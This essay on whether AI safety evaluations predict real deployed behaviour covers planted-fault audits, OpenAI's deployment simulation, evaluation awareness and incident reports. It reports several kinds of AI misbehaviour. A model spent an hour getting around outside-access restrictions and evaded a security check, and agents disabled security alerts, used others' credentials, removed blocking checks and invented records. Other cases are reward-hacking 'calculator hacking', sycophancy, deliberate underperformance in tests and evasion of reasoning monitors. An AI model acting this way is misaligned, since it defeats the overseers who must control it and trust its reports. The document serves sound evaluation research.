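Their main target is scaffold-generalisation. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and then has to answer whether it will. An agent in a similar position would see messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and an email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade affected it, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself. It could also take many other actions, each of which might change what it saw next. To answer the questionnaire accurately, a model would need to predict its behaviour in conditions very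 unlike the questionnaire's.

These reasons for doubt are not proof, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is still open. Psychologists can use questionnaires to measure extraversion because the answers correlate with how outgoing people are, and language models' answers might correlate with agents' behaviour too.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), by contrast, found that refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to safety with tools. It used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refused in conversation with what they did when they had tools. In some cases, models carried out as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses 95% of improper refund requests in chat, so the chat test predicts that it will pay out on 5%. If, once it had tools, it carried out 66% of the requests it had refused and all of those it had not, it would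 pay out on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.66 ≈ 68% of improper requests.

The researchers examined the internal activity of five models. In four, the signal associated with refusing in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five models, so the weaker signal was only part of the cause.

The retailer can avoid the scaffold problem by testing the assistant with the tools it will use in deployment. It is harder to ensure that the results generalise to new situations, because any test covers only some situations and the model may recognise them as tests. A few serious exceptions are enough to refute a claim that an agent is safe, so that claim requires much more generalisation than a claim that the assistant respects the refund limit on ordinary orders.

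### From single prompts to developing conversations

Even a test with real tools may stop after one request, while real users often continue the conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which bases its advice on the company's own experience of testing models, warns that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

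Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user wants to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore recommends having another language model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

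Failure rates for whole conversations are not comparable with failure rates for single replies. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, 9.6% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one inappropriate reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A developer who switched from scoring replies to scoring conversations could therefore see the failure rate rise almost tenfold without any change in the model. The chance of an inappropriate reply may also rise as a persistent user continues the conversation. A model that never fails on the first four messages but fails on the fifth 20% of the time would get a perfect score on a single-prompt test.

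*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the open-source models it tested gave safe replies to 85–100% of opening messages, but that their safety at that point did not reliably predict how they behaved later in long conversations with hostile users.

But simulated users may introduce a different error. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the results from simulated patients had little relation to those from real people. The retailer should therefore compare simulated conversations with real ones before it treats the simulated failure rate as a forecast.

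Anthropic also warns against measuring safety by refusal rates alone. A model that refuses to discuss suicide would do well on that measure while leaving a person in crisis without help. It recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. According to Ryan, the company also notes that seemingly minor choices can change the results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the testers arrange the options.

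### Estimating how many faults an assessment misses

A review can show that a test is flawed, but not how likely the test is to miss a model with a serious fault. To estimate that, researchers can train models to have known faults and give them to testers who don't know what the faults are. The share of faults that the testers find is the *detection rate*, d. If the testers are also given sound models, the share of these in which they report a fault is the *false-alarm rate*, f. The rates d and f correspond to q₁ and q₀ in Kaur's analysis of red-teaming.

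Let π be the probability, before the assessment, that a new model has a fault. After a clean result, the probability is

P(fault | clean) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose the probability of a fault before testing, π, is 5% and there are no false alarms. If the assessment detects 90% of faults, a clean result lowers that probability to 0.005/0.955 = 0.5%. If it detects only 30%, a clean result lowers it to 0.035/0.985 = 3.6%, yet the two reports could look identical.

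| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

A high false-alarm rate makes alarms much less reliable but has little effect on the reliability of clean results. If a model has a 5% chance of having a problem, and the test has a 90% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.7%. But only 19% of alarms would be genuine, and a developer who kept seeing false alarms might start to dismiss them.

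Researchers also need many planted faults to estimate the detection rate, d, well. If testers find nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If d were 55%, the probability of a fault after a clean result would be 2.3%, compared with 0.5% if d were 90%.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an experiment called an *auditing game*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's replies during training. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found the objective. The fourth team, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

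All four teams examined the same model, so the game tested only one fault, and the teams had different kinds of access. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a detection rate of 75%. The one team that failed is the closest comparison for an outside tester who can only converse with a model. A single team is too little evidence for a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that such a tester would do as well as the developer's own staff.

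### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The detection rate for planted faults is a surrogate for the detection rate for natural faults, which is what the developer wants to know. Suppose half of natural faults resemble the planted ones, and the assessment finds 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Its detection rate for natural faults is then 50%, and a clean result leaves a 2.6% probability of a fault, rather than the 0.5% calculated from the planted faults.

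AuditBench, a collection of 56 models released in 2026, allows a broader check than the auditing game. Each model has one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and doesn't reveal it when asked. An automated investigator found behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour. Some tools that worked well on their own did not make the investigator more successful. Detection rates therefore depend on how researchers planted the behaviours and who uses the tools, as well as on the tools themselves.

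Natural faults may differ even more from planted ones. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, because it thought the instruction also covered notifications from the monitoring system. The agent had no hidden objective, and the fault would appear only when an instruction like this coincided with a security alert. An assessment could therefore find every hidden objective that researchers planted and still miss this fault.

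Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often train the model to conceal them, while a natural fault may be obvious to anyone who looks in the right place. The detection rate for planted faults is therefore not a reliable lower or upper limit on the rate for natural faults.

A developer could check whether planted faults resemble natural ones by running an assessment on old models whose natural faults were discovered only after release, using testers who had not heard of those faults. If the testers found a much smaller share of these than of the planted faults, the developer should use the lower detection rate. Even this sample would leave out faults that nobody has discovered, which are probably the hardest to find.

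OpenAI also uses *auditor agents*, AI systems that search for misbehaviour by changing a task, observing the model's response and trying again. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These faults arose naturally, so the auditors can clearly find some that matter. But their detection rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many faults they missed.

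### How a developer argues from a clean assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the results of its alignment assessment as one of four arguments that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have a severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. Those results and Anthropic's experience with its earlier models each suggest that such a misalignment is "unlikely". Anthropic's experience with adversarially designed training and its analysis of how it trained these models each suggest that one is "somewhat unlikely".

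The overall conclusion is stronger than any of Anthropic's four arguments would support alone, which is reasonable if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Suppose two assessments each detect 30% of faults. If they miss faults independently, 49% of faults escape both, and two clean results reduce a 5% probability of a fault to 2.5%. If they miss the same faults, the second adds nothing, and the probability is 3.6%, the same as after one clean result. The four arguments probably overlap to some extent. Anthropic's good experience with earlier models depends partly on assessments of those models, which may have missed the same kinds of faults as the current ones.

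Anthropic is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that the expected harm is low, but acknowledges that such faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The detection-rate calculation supports treating the two cases separately. A fault that affects nearly everything a model does will probably show up in most tests, so a clean result is strong evidence against it, but much weaker evidence against a fault that appears only under conditions the testers did not think to create.

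Anthropic also warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company considers its measures of this imperfect, and that a model could underperform on purpose to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. An assessment that finds 90% of faults in models that don't recognise it as a test could find a much smaller share in models that do. The planted faults should therefore include some that a model hides when it suspects a test.

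Outside reviewers have questioned how well developers' evidence supports their claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a February 2026 Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the range on most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They may have judged correctly, but they were few and their employer had an interest in the answer.

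*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 blog post, mainly objects that developers often publish results from dangerous-capability tests that look strong and usually don't explain why those results indicate safety.

Both criticisms concern capabilities. Speaking of tests more generally, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. A developer could make its claims easier to judge by publishing, for each kind of fault, how many planted examples the testers found, what access they had, and how many false alarms they raised.

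## Forecasts checked against real use after release

A developer can also check how well it understands a model by predicting its behaviour in writing and comparing the predictions with what happens. In April 2024, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published an early proposal for scoring such predictions, Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. The paper calls the exercise a *prediction evaluation* and describes how a regulator might run one. The developer submits a model along with its initial test results. The regulator then writes a second, more varied set of tests and describes them to the developer, who must predict, without running the tests, whether the model will succeed at each one. Someone then runs the tests, and the regulator grades the predictions.

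These predictions are about further tests, not behaviour after release, so the grade is only an indirect measure of how well a developer can predict real use. Chan argues that a developer who cannot predict a model's results on unfamiliar tests probably cannot predict what it will do for real users. But a developer who predicts every test result correctly might still be surprised by what users ask for.

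Grading predictions also requires a baseline. If a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, anyone can be right 90% of the time by always predicting success. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The direction of an error matters too, because a developer who underestimates a dangerous ability may release a harmful model. But if the regulator penalised only underestimates, developers would avoid penalties by overestimating every ability, so Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction. Chan acknowledges that a developer might learn as much from running more tests as from predicting the results.

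### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has gone further by comparing forecasts with real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the details. The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
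2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Estimate and freeze.** The researchers fix a marking procedure for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of simulated replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. **Compare.** After release, they apply the same marking procedure to real conversations with the new model.

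For example, the retailer could take 100,000 messages from last month's support chats and have a new version of its assistant answer each one. If the marking model flags 900 replies, the forecast is 900 per 100,000. If it then flags 1,350 per 100,000 in the first month of real use, the multiplicative error is 1.5. The retailer would not have to invent questions or guess how common each kind is, but it would be assuming that next month's customers resemble last month's.

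OpenAI's researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. The researchers forecast rates for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes and reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards, for a total of 60 forecasts.

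### Comparing the forecasts with a guess of no change

Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcome. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The correlation calculated from the published rates for that release is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a guess that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

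*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes a formal comparison with this guess. If a forecast gives a category the rate p and its actual rate turns out to be k, the loss is

−[k × ln p + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)].

The loss is lowest when p equals k. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would have a lower average loss than the guess of no change. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p-value = 0.66), so the results did not support the hypothesis.

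The table shows six of the categories, in rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
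| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

A few common behaviours largely determine the average loss. With fabricated facts excluded, the simulation would have beaten the guess of no change, and with lying about tools excluded, it would have lost to that guess by much more. Rare behaviours barely affect the average, however serious they are. The forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5 (1.3 compared with 4.6), but this had almost no effect on the result. The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

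The simulation did better where behaviour changed most. Its forecast was closer to the actual new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI emphasises the large changes because they matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be. It can see only how far each forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the forecast was closer to the outcome in only four of them, so a large predicted change was not a reliable warning by itself.

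### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

A developer may only need to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts* predicted this. *Challenging Prompts* is a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, covering nine categories of harmful content. Across three releases, 13 of the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while *Challenging Prompts* correctly predicted seven.

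Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The models gave no unsafe replies to those prompts, so the scores tied at zero and could not predict a direction. This is a weakness of a small, fixed test, but it means the comparison partly reflects how little one category could detect. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

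Only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation predicted the direction of all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two. Changes within one release share a model, a set of users and a simulation method, so these 13 results are less informative than results from 13 separate releases would be. Showing trial-level surrogacy, which requires the relation to hold across many changes to a system, would require a much longer record.

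The simulation may do better on directions than on rates because the researchers compared simulated rates for both models, which cancels any error that affects them equally. The simulated rate of harassment, for example, was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, well below the actual 56.0. A developer could use that ratio to correct the next forecast:

36.5 × 56.0/37.6 = 54.4,

which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original 36.5. The correction doesn't always help, however. For sexual content, it lowers the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, when the actual rate was 110.2.

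### When OpenAI fixed its predictions

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which were therefore blind to the outcomes but relied on a method the team had updated after release.

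The researchers later found two mistakes in the analysis. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the guess of no change look worse than it was. They had also incorrectly converted results on the difficult prompts into rates. The table gives the p-values at each stage for the hypothesis that the simulation had a lower average loss than the alternative.

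| Version | Compared with no change | Compared with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The original forecasts did not beat either alternative at the usual 5% significance level. The corrected forecasts just reached that level against the difficult prompts, but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The difficult prompts were also not designed to measure rates, so the researchers estimated rates by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models.

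OpenAI reported every version, including corrections that weakened its case, rather than only the last row, so readers can see how much the result depended on small decisions. A company that wants others to rely on its forecasts should settle its method and make the forecasts before release.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI regards this as a form of reward hacking. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They later found the behaviour when they ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI could therefore have learned of it before release by running the audit, even though nobody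 had seen it in the older conversations that supplied the prompts.

Forecasting how often the behaviour would occur was much harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common as under GPT-5.2.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Let r(5.4→5.2) be its misbehaviour rate when it answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) its rate when it answers messages from its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

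r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)].

The first bracket measures the error from using old conversations, because the model and the simulation are the same and only the conversations differ. The second measures how far the simulated environment departs from the real one, because the conversations come from the same release. The two errors can offset each other. If old conversations multiplied a forecast by 1.5 and an unrealistic environment halved it, the forecast would be 0.75 times the actual rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

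The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users, but confirming that the fix worked would require another scored forecast.

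The mix of conversations still matters. Across the categories, the median variation in rates under a single model was larger than the median change between releases, although the largest changes came between releases. OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during these periods, which makes the weekly variation hard to interpret. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 cover just two weeks, so a forecast that was accurate then might not have stayed accurate.

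### Whether models recognise a replayed conversation

A replayed conversation should contain fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or real use. One monitor flagged written reasoning in which the model stated that someone was testing its alignment, and another flagged metagaming, which is reasoning about grading and oversight.

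| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76% |

The separate copy identified traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests often involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

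If a model is as likely to think it is being tested in a replayed conversation as in a real one, its suspicion should not bias the forecast. The figures suggest this is nearly true of GPT-5.2, but in this experiment the model was continuing its own old conversations. A newer model might notice that another model wrote the earlier replies, or be better at spotting flaws in the simulation. In a December 2026 article, OpenAI says that evaluation awareness is still a problem for deployment simulation, because inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that the environment is artificial.

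In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real work. According to Infobae, the models stated that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially improved its performance, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially worsened it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison between models' own guesses, because the researchers assigned the purpose themselves. It suggests that a test can mislead by making a model guess wrongly what the tester wants. This is less likely when the task comes from a real user, which is a further reason to test with real tasks.

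### Releases that bring new tools or abilities

A simulation built from old conversations can reveal new behaviour only if those conversations include requests that could trigger it. Calculator hacking met this condition because people were already asking such questions. Suppose the retailer's new assistant can change delivery addresses, which the old one could not. Few customers will have asked the old assistant for this, and those who did will have stopped after it refused. Replaying their messages would reveal little about how often the new assistant sends a parcel to the wrong address, or about fraudsters who start using it once they learn what it can do.

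The researchers also warn against treating their results as evidence that the method copes with sudden changes in what a model can do. All four releases they studied were chat models from one series, so the 2.5-fold limit on the error from old conversations applies to modest upgrades. For a new tool, a developer would need to run a pilot or report a range that allows for the untested share of use.

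Longer tasks raise a similar difficulty. In an article about the safety of long-running models, OpenAI says tests should match the mix and length of tasks in real deployment. A simulation built from five-minute chats cannot meet that standard for an agent that runs overnight.

Agents are also difficult to replay because their tools depend on a changing world. One task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, search the web or modify a database. The developer can rarely reconstruct all of this as it was, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm that the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its programming tool, Codex, and supplied the second model with four aids:

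- the record of the original task, so that an identical tool call gets an identical answer;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which some commands can actually run;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other tasks;
- access to network services that allows reading but not writing.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. This model picked it in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks, the simulated misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones.

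This shows that a simulation can look realistic to GPT-5.4, the judge, but a stronger model might still see differences. The record of the original task is also less useful when the new model takes different steps, which it will probably do whenever its behaviour has changed. The researchers used the agent version of the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of internal work, but they did not compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

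Kumari reports that Anthropic's recent system cards describe test scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure. This should make the scenarios harder for a model to recognise as tests. The results would predict how often danger arises only if Anthropic sampled the transcripts at random, since scenarios that testers choose for their danger will overstate its frequency.

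### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators usually cannot see a company's conversations with its users. OpenAI's researchers therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to much weaker models.

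Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 4 or 24. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside evaluator could use such a forecast to tell common failures from rare ones, but would often be wrong about whether a particular failure had become more frequent.

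Outsiders also rarely see a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's marking model uses to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Some categories should depend heavily on the reasoning. For example, OpenAI counts a reply as fabricating facts if the model states something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not.

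WildChat might also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers encourage other developers to test this on their own models. They also think agents need separate validation, since WildChat contains only chats. Newer public collections could help with this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measures past misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, partly from the public SWE-chat dataset. An outside evaluator could in principle replay these sessions with a new model, given copies of the code and realistic tools.

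For now, an outsider can contribute more by checking a developer's forecasts than by making rival ones. The developer could give an auditor its predictions and grading instructions before release. The auditor would then draw a random sample of real conversations under a confidentiality agreement and calculate the outcomes. This would keep the accuracy of private data without having the developer grade itself.

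### What the forecasts leave out

OpenAI says that its simulations cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, because such rare behaviour may appear too few times in a sample. For new kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4, the researchers set a higher threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in their 700,000 real conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The automated audit found no new kinds of misalignment. But the threshold assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the only evidence that it is this sensitive is one case, in which it found calculator hacking.

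The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. In real use, the new model's earlier replies would affect what the user writes next. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, and the 2.5-fold limit on errors from old conversations already includes some of this effect. But the marking model labelled only the last reply, so it could miss harm that builds up through replies that each look acceptable, as when a user slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

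The forecast and the later check could both miss the same failures. Suppose the marking model misses half of all fabricated facts, both in the simulation and in real use. If the true rate is 100 per 100,000, the forecast and the later count would both be 50. The comparison tests whether the simulation resembles real use, as measured by the marking model, but not whether the marking is right.

This risk grows if models' reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. If a new model hides its intentions more often than its predecessor, the measured rate of dishonesty could fall both in the simulation and after release while the true rate rises.

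The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The main study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and ChatGPT's business customers. It also excluded use of the models through other companies' software, which would include the retailer's assistant. Because that assistant has its own instructions, tools and customers, the retailer could not apply OpenAI's forecasts to it directly. The retailer could instead replay its own old conversations.

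OpenAI chose the categories, ran the simulations, supplied the marking model and analysed the results. Registering the forecasts limited its freedom to adjust them later. Readers can recalculate the scores from the published counts, but they cannot inspect the conversations or check the marks.

### Combining fixed tests, observation and audits

In its December article, OpenAI presents deployment simulation as one part of a broader approach. The company uses fixed tests to compare successive models on known problems, such as bypassing restrictions or hiding that a task has failed. It also observes models during training and in its own work, where the tasks are more varied, and uses auditor agents to search for failures.

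Each kind of evidence has a different gap. Fixed tests cover only failures that someone has thought of. Observation depends on what users ask and what the monitors can detect, and a safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the developer from learning what the model would have done next. Replaying a fixed set of real conversations with several models gives every model the same tasks, so differences in what users ask no longer affect the comparison. Audits can reach failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use but, as RBC-Ukraine points out, their results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a failure happens in practice.

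Suppose the retailer's auditors find a sequence of messages that makes its assistant pay the same refund twice in 30% of attempts. The retailer then replays 100,000 old conversations and sees no double refunds. These results are compatible because the first concerns people who know the trick and the second concerns past customers. By the rule of three, the rate among similar customers could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, or 300 double refunds in 10 million conversations. That limit doesn't apply once the trick spreads online, so the retailer should fix the fault even though its forecast for ordinary use is close to zero.

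OpenAI turns confirmed audit findings into new fixed tests, which can show whether a repair worked. It also says it has used deployment simulation to find blind spots in its older tests and to inform release decisions. It gives no formula for weighing a good forecast against a bad audit, and says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

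## What deployed systems and incident reports show

Scored forecasts like OpenAI's are still rare. Most public evidence on how test results compare with behaviour in deployment comes from developers' own accounts of failures. These accounts can show why a particular test missed a problem, but not how often tests miss problems.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

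OpenAI had run fixed tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and safety tests mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Its own experts had also spent a long time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI had run an A/B test with a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

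OpenAI's trial involved real users asking their own questions, so a difference in inputs is unlikely to explain why it missed the sycophancy. The behaviour became obvious within two days of the full release, so it was not too rare for a small trial to catch. The trial probably contained many sycophantic replies, and users rated them well. OpenAI had measured whether users liked the replies, which is a poor proxy for whether the replies were good for them. A larger trial with the same ratings would have produced a more precise result that was still misleading.

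The training made this worse. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI therefore used the same kind of rating in training the model and then in judging it. The retailer would have the same problem if it trained its assistant on customers' ratings. Customers like to hear that they will get a refund, even when the policy doesn't allow one, so ratings could rise in both training and the trial. Complaints would start only when the refunds failed to arrive.

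A short trial also misses effects that build up. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. OpenAI adds that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier. A flattering reply could therefore do more damage than before, even if the model had not changed.

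Sycophantic replies were common, but serious harm from them may have been rare. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If the replies seriously harmed one user in a million each week, that would be 500 people, but a small trial would probably include none of them.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases on expert judgement, even when A/B results look good. The experts' unease was the only check that indicated a problem, but one correct warning does not establish how reliable such warnings are. OpenAI does not say how often the same experts had felt uneasy about earlier updates. If they had felt uneasy about every one, their unease about this update would have meant little.

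### A model that kept working for longer than its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

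In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the task came with instructions to publish them on a public website. The model followed the task's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another task, the model evaded a security check through a series of steps that could each have looked acceptable.

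Test and use differed mainly in the length of the work. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no violation in the first task. Results from earlier models would not have helped either, because those models stayed within the restrictions by giving up, which a developer could easily mistake for a tendency to respect limits. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so good behaviour in the first hour may not predict behaviour in the tenth.

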